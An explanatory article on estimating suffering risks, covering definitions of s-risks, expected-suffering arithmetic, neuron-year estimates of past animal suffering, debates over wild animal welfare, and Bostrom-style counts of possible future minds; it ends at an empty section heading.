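# Estimates of the probability and scale of suffering risks

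## What an estimate of astronomical suffering measures

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of a future that contains suffering on an astronomical scale. Most writers take this to mean severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Knutsson (2025) uses this wording in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, taking it from the researcher Tobias Baumann. The concern rests largely on how many beings could exist. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that if humans or their machines settle space, the population of beings able to suffer could grow far beyond that of present-day Earth, and that on some theories of consciousness it could include minds that run on computers. A few researchers have tried to estimate how likely such futures are and how much suffering they would contain.

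*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) describes three routes to suffering on this scale. It could be a side effect of people or machines pursuing another goal. For example, *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which developers optimise AI systems for performance and unintentionally hurt them. The suffering could also be deliberate, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or it could arise in nature with no powerful agent involved, for instance if wild animals suffer on many planets.

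Definitions differ on how much suffering counts as "vastly" more. Baumann requires several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than current suffering, so factory farming does not qualify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses all suffering in human history as its comparison, which on a literal reading leaves out animals. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor require the suffering to be significant relative to the amount one already expects in the future. A pessimist who adopts their definition will therefore count fewer events as s-risks than an optimist does.

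### Probability, sentience and moral weight

There is no record of past galactic civilisations from which to calculate how often they cause astronomical suffering, so the probabilities in this field are subjective probabilities, or credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly a person believes a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers often model opinions as such numbers and learning as updating them. But a credence of 0.7 doesn't show whether it is based on months of work or half a minute of introspection. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, warns on the website Reducing Suffering that most of the probabilities there are quick intuitive guesses, given as numbers only because numbers are somewhat more specific than words like "probable".

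The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £1,000 has an expected value of minus £10, although anyone who takes the gamble loses either £1,000 or nothing. Expected suffering is the sum of the amount of suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, and it may not equal the amount in any of those futures.

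Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls such experiences valenced and says that any being that has them deserves moral concern, even if it cannot reason or talk.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which collected forecasts from 67 people, defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, including simulated brains as well as AI systems. Participants were told to consider only minds whose welfare capacity (how good or bad their experiences can be) is at least roughly that of a typical human. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) instead uses the term for AI systems that show enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they feel anything. Estimating the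 number of beings that can suffer from a count of digital minds in Shiller's sense therefore also requires a probability that such systems are sentient.

Moral weight is how much a being's suffering or happiness counts compared with a typical human's. The best-known attempt to work it out is Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, which concerns farmed animals and starts from an individual's welfare range: the distance between the best and the worst state it can be in at a given time. To get from there to a moral weight, the project makes four assumptions:

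- One ought to maximise expected welfare (utilitarianism).
- Welfare consists wholly of experiences that feel good or bad (hedonism).
- Good and bad experiences of equal intensity affect welfare equally (valence symmetry).
- Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them (unitarianism).

Anyone who accepts all four can give a chicken's suffering less weight than a human's only to the extent that the chicken has less capacity to feel. Someone who rejects unitarianism could give it less weight, or more, even at the same intensity.

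### The sum behind an estimate

Put together, these concepts give a basic formula:

expected suffering = the sum, over all possible futures, of (probability × number of beings × share who suffer × intensity × duration × moral weight)

In an invented example, one possible future has a probability of 1%. It contains 10 billion digital minds, each with a moral weight of 1. A fifth of them suffer for ten years each, at half the intensity of the worst human suffering. If the unit is one year of the worst human suffering, this future contains 10 billion × 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 billion units. Multiplied by its 1% probability, it adds 100 million units to expected suffering. The estimator then does the same for every other future and adds up the results.

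An estimate has to multiply the factors within each possible future before averaging across futures, because multiplying the factors' separate averages gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. Suppose that two futures are equally likely. One has 10 beings, of whom a tenth suffer, and the other has 1,000 beings, of whom half suffer. The futures contain 1 and 500 sufferers, so the expected number is 250.5. The average population is 505 and the average share who suffer is 30%, which multiply to only 151.5. An estimate that treats population and the share who suffer as unrelated will be too low if the largest civilisations also tend to have the highest share, and too high if they tend to have the lowest.

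Most of the factors are empirical: how likely a future is, how many beings it holds, what share of them suffer and for how long. But estimating them requires some decisions about concepts. One such decision is how to count digital minds. In Shiller's example, one AI model on one cluster of chips provides conversations for a hundred virtual friends, and Shiller counts a hundred minds because users would. Caviola and Saad looked for a suitable rule for telling digital minds apart, did not find one, and left the matter out of their survey's assumptions. Duration also needs defining, since it could mean time on a clock or time as the being experiences it, and the two may differ between species or between brains and computers.

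Intensity is also an empirical matter, though it is hard to observe in other species, and it is easy to count twice. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that, under hedonism, the project's weights are estimates of how intense an animal's good and bad states can be relative to a human's. Suppose that a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, a figure Rethink Priorities uses purely for illustration, and that for both species the worst state is as far below neutral as the best is above it. A chicken halfway between neutral and its own worst state then has an intensity of 0.5 on the chicken scale. Multiplying this by a moral weight of 0.1 gives 0.05 of the worst human suffering. An estimator who has already put the intensity at 0.05 on the human scale and then applies the weight as well gets 0.005, a tenth of the correct figure. Lifespan can be counted twice in the same way. Rethink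 Priorities defines an individual's whole capacity for welfare as welfare range multiplied by lifespan, so a formula that already multiplies by duration should include only the welfare range.

The estimate depends on moral judgement through the moral weight, unless one accepts assumptions like the four above, and through the multiplication itself. Multiplying intensity by the number of sufferers means assuming that mild pain in enough beings is as bad as agony in a few. Tomasik leans towards rejecting this assumption, on the view that small everyday pains do not really matter and that no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme ones. On such a view, the share who suffer should include only those who suffer extremely, so someone who holds it would report a different total from someone who does not, even if their forecasts were identical.

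### Four claims that sound alike

Happiness appears nowhere in the formula. That is one reason why people who write about astronomical suffering so easily talk past each other, because they make at least four different claims in similar words:

- Suffering will exceed some threshold, such as a hundred times all the suffering on Earth so far.
- Space settlement will cause more suffering than it prevents.
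- The future will be net negative, meaning that its suffering will outweigh its happiness and other goods at a stated exchange rate (the number of units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering).
- Expected suffering is large.

A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. One unit equals all the suffering on Earth so far, happiness is measured on the same scale, and the threshold is 100 units.

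| Possible future | Probability | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out early | 4% | 1 | 2 |
| A flourishing civilisation | 93% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A cruel civilisation | 3% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Suffering passes the threshold in both futures with a large civilisation, so the probability that it does is 96%. But if one unit of happiness outweighs one unit of suffering, only the cruel civilisation is net negative, so the probability of a net-negative future is 3%. Vast suffering is almost certain here because even a very good civilisation, if large enough, contains more suffering than one planet does.

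Expected suffering is about 3,930 units. The cruel civilisation has only a 3% chance but accounts for 3,000 of those units, or about three quarters. This illustrates DiGiovanni's remark that one can be optimistic overall and still give priority to avoiding the worst cases.

If only the exchange rate changes, so that it takes 2,000 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering, every row of the table becomes net negative. The probability of a net-negative future rises from 3% to 100%, although the forecaster expects the same events as before. A published probability of a net-negative future is therefore incomplete without the exchange rate used to calculate it.

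The table doesn't show what would happen if humans did not settle space, and the claim about space settlement depends on this. Suppose an alien civilisation would then settle the same region and cause 5,000 units of suffering. The flourishing human civilisation, which causes 1,000 units, would prevent more suffering than it causes, although it would still be far over the threshold. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) works through a similar case. If settlement guided by human values causes half as much suffering as settlement by aliens, it reduces expected suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%.

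Human values might not stay in control. If there is an even chance that forces as harmful as the aliens take over the settlement that starts from Earth, the required chance of aliens rises from 50% to 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to put the chance above that. Tomasik puts the probability that settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces at roughly 70%. That figure leaves out happiness, which Tomasik grants settlement would plausibly increase too. On the website Reducing Suffering, causing "net suffering" means causing more suffering than one prevents, so an act that causes 1 unit and prevents 4 prevents 3 units of net suffering. A reader who takes "net" to mean happiness minus suffering would misread the estimate as a 70% chance of a net-negative future, which Tomasik did not assert there.

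Althaus and Gloor distinguish a future that contains vast suffering from one that is bad overall. They write that an event creating 10²⁵ unhappy beings is an s-risk even in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Such a future has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and many people would call it good overall. The unhappy beings would still outnumber the humans alive today by more than a quadrillion to one. The example fits a little awkwardly with their own threshold, which depends on how much suffering someone already expects. Someone who expected 10³⁰ equally unhappy beings might not find another 10²⁵ significant. On the usual definition, though, the example clearly counts as an s-risk, and Knutsson agrees that futures with many fortunate lives are s-risks if they also contain vast severe suffering.

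Usage of the term "s-risk" varies. An s-risk researcher who replied to the forum post *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks* says they have no perfectly clear definition, but generally reserves the term for astronomical suffering that is enough to make the value of the future negative. This combines the threshold with the net balance, and would exclude the case of the 10²⁵ if the happy beings outweigh the unhappy ones. Sources also disagree about whether s-risks are existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as risks that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, class s-risks as a kind of existential risk. Althaus and Gloor deny that their example is an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future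 would be better still if the unhappy beings were happy.

The expected value of the future can also be positive even if the future will probably be net negative. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay puts expected future happiness above expected suffering, weighting extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. It adds that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the happiness is in a few unlikely scenarios. With invented numbers, an 80% chance of a future worth −1 and a 20% chance of one worth +1,000 give an expected value of +199.2. Shiller finds a similar difference between the median and expected number of digital minds. Virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters make up most of the median forecast, while the expected number depends mostly on simulated people and replacements for office workers, which could exist in enormous numbers in a few unlikely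 scenarios.

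## How much suffering there has been on Earth so far

The usual definition of an s-risk compares a possible future with all the suffering on Earth so far, so applying it literally requires a figure for past suffering, which nobody has measured. The nearest substitute is in Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commissioned. It estimates the total neuron-years of all animals over the history of life, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. The estimate is between 1 × 10³² and 7 × 10³² neuron-years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten.

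### Neurons alive today

The blog's estimate begins with the animals alive now. It multiplies the population of each large group by the number of neurons per animal in one representative species, where that number is known or can be guessed. Three groups account for nearly all the neurons.

Nematodes are tiny worms that live in soil and on the sea floor. Samples from 12 sites around the world averaged 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. These came from roughly the top 10 centimetres, so the blog doubles the number to allow for deeper worms, for a total of 3 × 10²⁰ in the world's soils. Sea-floor surveys add another 9 × 10¹⁹. Multiplying the sum by the 302 neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a one-millimetre nematode that many laboratories study, gives about 1.2 × 10²³ neurons. An older source reports several million nematodes per square metre of land and sea floor, which would raise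 the neuron count to 7.7 × 10²³.

Soils also hold about 10¹⁹ arthropods, mostly mites and springtails (small six-legged relatives of insects). The blog treats 1–5% of them as fruit flies, with 100,000 to 200,000 neurons each, and the rest as springtails, with 5,800. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons; Tomasik extrapolated the 5,800 from the fruit fly by body size. Soil arthropods add 1 to 2 × 10²³ neurons to the estimate.

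Fish contribute between 4 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ neurons. Acoustic surveys suggest that the oceans hold about 10 billion tonnes of fish, but the number of neurons depends on how big the fish are, because small fish have more brain for their weight. The blog's upper figure assumes that nearly all the fish that people don't catch are the size of a bristlemouth, a deep-sea fish that weighs about a third of a gram. Humans together have about 6 × 10²⁰ neurons, well under 1% of the total.

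The blog puts the number of neurons alive now at 10²³ to 10²⁴ in its abstract, 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ in its summary, and 1 to 3 × 10²⁴ in its full report. Most of the difference comes from the nematodes. The full report's upper figure for them, 2.7 × 10²⁴ neurons, would require about 9 × 10²¹ worms, a hundred times the blog's own count for the sea floor. This looks like an error of two decimal places. The summary's range fits the rest of the blog's numbers best.

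### From today's neurons to the whole of history

The lower figure for history is 1.08 × 10³² neuron-years. The blog multiplies a low estimate of the number of neurons in animals today, 2.29 × 10²³, by the roughly 470 million years since insects evolved. This undercounts by leaving out everything that lived earlier, but overcounts by assuming that the number of neurons has stayed the same since insects evolved, although they diversified slowly and began to fly only about 324 million years ago. The blog suggests that these errors may roughly cancel.

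For the upper figure, the blog starts 540 million years ago, when many animal groups appeared in a short time. It assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell in proportion to the total mass of plants and animals. Using masses taken from a published graph at intervals of 100 million years, it gets 6.84 × 10³² neuron-years. Most of the mass is plants, so the method relies on animals having increased and decreased in proportion to plants. The result also implies that an average of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ neurons were alive at a time, which is more than the abstract allows for today, so the problem with the nematodes may affect the upper figure too.

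A separate calculation for vertebrates gives 1.5 to 5.3 × 10³¹ neuron-years. It multiplies the number of fish neurons today by 360 million years and adds a small amount for vertebrates on land. The blog uses 360 million years because predatory fish diversified around then, which it takes as a sign that fish had become abundant.

Geochemists have a better method for the history of life as a whole. Live Science's *More than duodecillion cells have existed on Earth in its history*, by one of the researchers, explains how they reconstructed how much carbon living things have taken up since life began, partly from oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits. They then used today's ratio of carbon uptake to cells to conclude that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever existed. Nearly all of these were microbes, so the total is of little use for estimating suffering. Like the neuron count, the estimate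 also applies a present-day ratio to hundreds of millions of years or more. Neuron-years do have one advantage over a count of individuals, because they can be estimated without knowing how long each animal lived, which for nematodes could be anything from three days to 15 years.

### Humans, wild animals and livestock

Neurons are only one possible unit. A person who thinks that each animal counts equally, or that only some kinds count, needs the populations themselves. Reducing Suffering has rough figures for the number alive at any one time, which Tomasik describes as amateur estimates:

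| Group | Alive at one time |
|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion |
| Livestock (land vertebrates) | 24 billion |
| Wild birds | 100–400 billion |
| Wild mammals | 100 billion–1 trillion |
| Reptiles | 10¹¹–10¹⁴ |
| Amphibians | 10¹¹–10¹⁴ |
| Fish | 10¹³–10¹⁵ or more |
| Land arthropods | 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
| Nematodes | 10²⁰–10²² |

The ranges are wide because field studies cover few places and their results differ. One study found about 10,000 reptiles per square kilometre on the floor of an Indian rainforest, while another found 3.5 million per square kilometre in a forest in Puerto Rico. Tomasik multiplies densities like these by the area of the tropics. The upper figure for mammals is the number of birds multiplied by 2.25, a ratio other researchers derived from British data.

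Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that about 107 billion humans have ever lived and assumes an average life of 30 years, which makes 3.2 trillion years of human life. The totals for wild animals are far larger. The philosopher Kahane estimates in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that quadrillions, perhaps quintillions, of sentient beings have suffered over evolutionary history, and adds that the number may well be higher. It is much higher if fish are sentient, since even 10¹³ fish at a time, each living for ten years, add up to about 360 quintillion over 360 million years.

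Livestock can be counted by the number killed each year or the number alive at any moment. According to DiGiovanni, people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Far fewer are alive at any moment, because most are chickens, and American farms kill many of those at five to seven weeks old. If each chicken lives six weeks, one place in a shed holds almost nine in succession each year. The number alive is the right figure for comparing amounts of experience, since it already accounts for short lives. Tomasik checked the number alive against slaughter figures and found reasonable agreement for the United States. For the world, the same method gave about 10 billion chickens, while the official statistics give 18 to 20 billion, so the livestock total could be wrong by a factor of two.

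### How long a trillion minds would take to pass the threshold

Suppose a future civilisation contains a trillion minds, each with as much experience per year as a human, and suffering makes up the same share of experience as it did in the past. The time these minds would take to match all past suffering then depends only on whose past experience we count.

If only humans count, the past contains 3.2 trillion years of life, which a trillion minds would match in a little over three years. If every neuron counts equally, whatever animal it belongs to, the past contains 10³² neuron-years. A human brain has about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so that total equals about 1.2 × 10²¹ human-brain-years, which a trillion minds would take 1.2 billion years to match.

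The same division works for other groups. The table uses the blog's ranges except in the row for land vertebrates, which applies the blog's present-day counts of wild mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to the past 300 to 350 million years.

| Whose past experience counts | Past total in human-brain-years | Time for a trillion minds to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.2 × 10¹² | 3 years |
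| Wild land vertebrates | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 400,000 to 11 million years |
| All vertebrates | 1.7 to 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 170 to 610 million years |
| All animals | 1.2 to 8 × 10²¹ | 1.2 to 8 billion years |

These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the neuron counts, which is a factor of ten. That uncertainty matters much less than which animals are counted. Leaving out all invertebrates shortens the time by a factor of about 7 to 13, and leaving out fish as well shortens it by a further factor of tens to hundreds. Counting only humans shortens it from hundreds of thousands of years or more to three years.

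Someone could also count every animal as equal to a human, regardless of its brain. If 10¹⁹ soil arthropods were alive at any given time over 470 million years, they alone would have lived a total of 4.7 × 10²⁷ years. A trillion minds would need almost five quadrillion years to match that.

The times in the table are how long it would take to match past suffering. The definition requires future suffering to vastly exceed past suffering, and if that means a hundredfold, every time is a hundred times longer. A larger population shortens the times in proportion, and matching the lower neuron-weighted total within a century would take about 12 quintillion minds. A future of a trillion miserable people lasting a thousand years, which almost anyone would call a catastrophe on an astronomical scale, would contain three hundred times the human total but only about a millionth of the lower neuron-weighted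 total.

The assumption that the future minds suffer for the same share of the time as past animals did is also a strong one. If animals suffered for a tenth of the time, and the future minds suffer all the time at the same intensity, they need 120 million years instead of 1.2 billion. If they suffer for only a thousandth of the time, they need 120 billion years.

### Whether factory farming caused a large fraction

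DiGiovanni writes that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, but Kahane thinks factory farming is far too recent to have made a dramatic difference to the balance of good and bad so far. From the counts above, we can work out what would have to be true for each view to be right.

The world's chickens, pigs, cattle and goats have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ neurons in total, based on figures from Eukaryote Writes Blog. If that many neurons had been on factory farms for all 50 years from 1970 to 2020, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁰ neuron-years, or six trillionths of the lower estimate for all animals in history. This overestimates the total for these species, since people kept fewer animals in 1970 and not all farms are factory farms.

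If "a large fraction" means at least a tenth, a neuron-year on a factory farm would have to contain about 18 billion times as much suffering as an average neuron-year in the wild. The factor falls to almost 3 billion if only vertebrates can suffer, and to about 6 million if fish can't suffer either. It is hard to see how factory farms could be that much worse than the wild, though they may well be worse.

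Counting animals instead of neurons makes little difference. Fifty years of livestock at today's numbers comes to 1.2 trillion animal-years. Wild birds have existed for much longer than a million years. At the low estimate of 100 billion birds, one million years alone comes to 100,000 trillion animal-years, more than 80,000 times the livestock total.

The remark is plausible if wild animals get almost no weight, or if it covers only humans and the animals they keep. Humans have lived a combined 3.2 trillion years, so if a year of a farmed animal's life contains as much suffering as a year of a human's, factory farming accounts for about a quarter of the two groups' total suffering. If each life is weighted by its number of neurons, the share is about 0.2%, and a neuron-year in a farmed animal would have to contain around fifty times as much suffering as one in a human to raise the share to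 a tenth. Whether that is credible depends on how much a chicken can feel. But if wild animals get more than a minute weight, Kahane's view of the timescale is right.

### How much of past experience was suffering

Neuron-years measure experience at best, rather than suffering. Eukaryote Writes Blog describes what it measures as the work that neurons do, and a brain in agony counts the same as a brain asleep. Some of the neurons may also belong to animals that feel nothing. Nematodes, which have 302 neurons each, make up between 45% and 70% of the neurons in the blog's summary. However, Tomasik conjectures that mite brains are far more efficient per neuron than human brains, in which case weighting all neurons equally could give mites too little weight.

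Estimating suffering from experience also requires knowing how much wild animals suffer, which is disputed. In *Towards welfare biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that under reasonable conditions the average wild animal suffers more than it enjoys. Ng called this the Buddhist Premise and gave an informal argument and a mathematical proof.

The informal argument starts from the fact that in a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed, however many it produces. Many fish, amphibians and small mammals have large litters or broods and invest little in each of their young, so most of the young die early, from hunger, disease or predators. An animal that dies within days of birth has had little time to enjoy anything that could make up for a painful death. Kahane, who relies on a version of this argument, notes that in many such species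 more than 90% of the young die early.

The proof contained a mistake. In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng published a correction showing that in Ng's model, either suffering or enjoyment can predominate. The original proof left out an evolutionary pressure. Suffering uses up an animal's resources, and the more often members of a species suffer, the more resources they lose. When early death is almost certain, intense pain therefore brings less reproductive advantage, and natural selection should favour milder pain.

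Whether suffering outweighs happiness can depend on how painful an early death is. In a hypothetical example, a pair of fish has 1,000 young, of which 998 die early and two survive, and each survivor has 100 units of happiness over its life. If each early death involves one unit of suffering, the brood has 998 units of suffering and 200 of happiness. If natural selection has reduced the pain of an early death to a tenth of a unit, suffering falls to about 100 units, which is less than the happiness.

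Groff concludes only that suffering need not predominate, not that wild animals are happy on balance. He suspects the 1995 result had more influence than people realised, because much of the writing on wild animals cites it, often through several sources that all trace back to it.

Kahane's argument partly answers the correction. Selection acts only on what affects reproduction, and the pain of an animal that is already dying no longer affects it. Kahane adds, crediting Gary O'Brien, that a mechanism for switching off such useless pain would be such a burden that selection would work against it. However, Groff's point doesn't require such a mechanism, since a species could evolve milder pain in general. Both pressures may be real, but neither argument establishes how strong they are.

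Tomasik never put much weight on the proof, which he considered too speculative and not very biologically realistic. In his reply to Groff, he recommends watching videos of wild animals, reading about their lives and forming a judgement from the emotions the animals display, though he admits that people who do this tend to read human feelings into animals. Because he thinks pleasure cannot outweigh extreme suffering, he believes that suffering dominates in nature whatever the models show. He thinks most of the disagreement is about values rather than facts.

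The s-risk threshold compares future suffering with past suffering, so it depends on how intense pain in the wild was and how much of the time it lasted, not on whether pleasure outweighed it. Groff and Ng's correction is therefore relevant here too. If the deaths of animals that died young over hundreds of millions of years were mostly mild, total past suffering is smaller than the number of deaths suggests, and future suffering could exceed it sooner.

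### A threshold that looks forward

The Center on Long-Term Risk no longer defines s-risks by comparison with past suffering. Its *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, originally used the older definition, but the page now opens with Althaus and Gloor's, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering.

A civilisation could exceed the older threshold just by being large enough. By the lower neuron estimate, all past suffering equals 470 million years of suffering at today's level, so a million planets like present-day Earth would match it in 470 years. If mild suffering counts, even a utopia spread over many galaxies would exceed the threshold once its inhabitants had had enough headaches. The talk's definition excludes the headaches by requiring severe suffering, roughly at the level of factory farming, but it doesn't exclude the million Earths.

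In the newer definition, "expected future suffering" means only action-relevant suffering, as Center on Long-Term Risk explains. DiGiovanni describes this as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. Without this restriction, every preventable catastrophe could look insignificant next to vast suffering in places that nobody from Earth can ever reach.

It also invites an objection. Suppose a catastrophe that would cause a million units of suffering is 99.9999999% certain to happen, and no other suffering is expected. Expected future suffering is then already 999,999.999 units. If the catastrophe happens, the total is only a thousandth of a unit higher than expected, which is hardly significant. On this reading, an astronomical catastrophe fails to count as an s-risk because it is almost certain to happen.

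The natural reply is to compare the future with the catastrophe to the future without it, and ask whether the difference in suffering is significant relative to expected suffering. Here the difference is a million units, nearly all the suffering people expect, so the catastrophe qualifies as a suffering risk. It would also qualify if the difference were compared only with the suffering expected from other causes.

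Oddly, under both repairs, whether an event counts as an s-risk can still depend on the probability of an unrelated event. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering, and a second has a 0.01% chance of causing a million. Each adds 100 units to expected suffering, for a total of 200. The first disaster would cause five times that total, so it is an s-risk. If new evidence then raises the chance of the second disaster to 50%, expected suffering rises to 500,100 units. The first disaster would cause about 0.2% of that, so it no longer qualifies, although it is as likely and as bad as before.

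This is less strange if the term is meant to pick out the risks that most deserve attention, since a disaster can become a lower priority when a much worse one becomes likely. But before researchers can apply the newer threshold, they must estimate how much suffering to expect from every future that people could still influence. The older threshold instead requires an estimate of past suffering, which is difficult because it involves counting worms and deciding how much weight to give their experience.

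## How many sentient beings the far future could hold

Whether a future could pass either threshold depends largely on how many beings it could hold. Published figures range from about 20 billion people still to be born to 10⁵⁸ human lives. Most come from writers on existential risk and on longtermism, the view that people today should be particularly concerned about the far future. They wanted to know what humanity would lose by dying out early, so they counted human lives, or digital minds comparable to humans, and left out other animals.

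### If people stay on Earth

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom imagined a population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) assumed a population of 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, lasting a million years, which gives about 10¹⁴ lives.

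The assumption that humanity will last a million years is a judgement. Humanity's survival so far suggests that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping it out in any given year, and mammal species last one to ten million years on average. Newberry tries several such benchmarks, which give totals from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ lives. The highest total assumes that humanity lasts as long as the usual gap between mass extinctions. People might destroy themselves much sooner, but Newberry still considers a million years conservative, because such risks could remove at most those million years, whereas good safeguards could extend them to hundreds of millions.

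The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also gives a figure of 10¹⁴ expected future lives, but uses different assumptions. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century.

Earth might feed far more people than that. *Theoretical Limits to Growth* (2025) describes a 1967 calculation by de Wit, who divided the land into bands of latitude, estimated how much food photosynthesis could yield in each, and allowed 2,740 kilocalories per person per day. De Wit's limit was 1.022 trillion people, or 146 billion if each also needs 750 square metres of living space. A trillion people for a billion years would make 10¹⁹ lives, which is about the highest plausible estimate for biological humans on Earth.

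Digital minds could be more numerous. Newberry supposes that 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth powers them, and that they turn energy into experience as efficiently as a human brain. This gives about 140 trillion minds at a time and 10¹⁸ lives over a million years. (The text allows 20 watts per mind, but the result uses 12. At 20 watts there would be about 85 trillion.)

These numbers are small compared with the total experience of past animals. The lower neuron-weighted total for all animals so far is equivalent to 1.2 × 10²¹ years of human-brain experience. If suffering makes up the same share of experience as it did for those animals, 11 billion people would take about 110 billion years to match their suffering, but Earth will stay habitable for only about one billion years. Even 140 trillion digital minds would need almost nine million years. A future with vastly more suffering than all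 past animals experienced would therefore almost certainly have to involve settling space, unless its inhabitants suffer much more of the time or more intensely than animals did. Exceeding past human suffering alone would not require settling space, since 11 billion people would match it in about 290 years.

### From starlight to minds

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimated that computers in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could run about 10³⁸ human-like minds at a time. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. If each mind lived for a century, there would be 10³⁸ lives per century. For biological humans, Bostrom assumed ten billion people per star, or 10²³ in total.

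*How big is the cosmic endowment?* (Bostrom, 2014), a passage from the book *Superintelligence*, extends the calculation to every star that probes from Earth could ever reach. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so most distant galaxies will move out of reach before a probe could get to them. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and probes at 99% of it about 2 × 10²⁰. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste rounds this to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, while Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a figure of 4 × 10²⁰.

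For biological humans, Bostrom assumes that a tenth of the stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. With 10²⁰ stars, that is 10¹⁹ planets × 10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10³⁵ lives. If people lived in rotating cylinders built in space instead of on planets, the total might be 10⁴³.

The digital figure takes more steps:

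1. A shell of solar collectors around a star like the Sun captures about 10²⁶ watts.
2. Computers close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take, turn this into about 10⁴⁷ operations per second.
3. With 10²⁰ stars, that makes 10⁶⁷ operations per second.
4. A typical star shines steadily for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or 30 billion years, so the total is 10⁸⁵ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on the book, gives the same number.
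5. Emulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a life of 100 subjective years takes roughly 10²⁷.
6. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives.

Compared with his 2003 estimate, Bostrom assumes ten million times as many stars and a hundred thousand times as much computation per star, but he also assumes that each mind requires ten times as much computation.

The 2013 paper's intermediate figures for space were at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of digital life. The second figure looks like a mistake. Bostrom equated it with 10⁷¹ operations, which leaves 10¹⁷ operations per year of life, but the 2003 paper had assumed that a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, 10⁷¹ operations would run human-like minds for about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years, roughly 30 million times fewer than the 2013 figure.

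Step 5 is the easiest to vary. If a mind needs 1,000 times as much computation, or 10²¹ operations per second, a life takes 10³⁰ operations and the total falls from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁵⁵. If it needs a thousandth as much, the total rises to 10⁶¹. Arbital multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10¹⁶, a hundredth of Bostrom's 2014 figure, but calls it doubtful that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse.

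The total amount of experience also depends on why each mind uses less energy. If engineers find a way to run the same mind on a thousandth of the energy, the same energy supports 1,000 times as much experience. But if each mind uses less energy because it is much simpler, it may be able to feel less, and total experience may not grow in proportion to the number of minds.

A thousandfold difference in how many minds a star could run hardly affects whether space settlement could exceed past suffering. By Arbital's figures, one star could run 10²⁶ minds at a time. If they suffered for the same share of the time as animals did, their suffering would match that of all animals so far in about six minutes, using the lower neuron-weighted total. With a thousandth as many minds, it would take just over four days.

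Readers of Bostrom's passage have suggested revising his estimate both up and down. One cites a physical upper bound of about 10¹²⁰ operations, enough for 10⁹³ lives if each takes as many operations as Bostrom assumes. Another cites the economist Robin Hanson's theory that fast-expanding alien civilisations may already occupy much of the universe, so settlers from Earth would meet them long before reaching the limits set by light speed. Someone replied that one could divide the estimate by about 1,000 to account for this. That would lower the number of beings originating from Earth, but not necessarily the total number of sentient beings, since the aliens may be sentient too.

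### Totals for each stage of settlement

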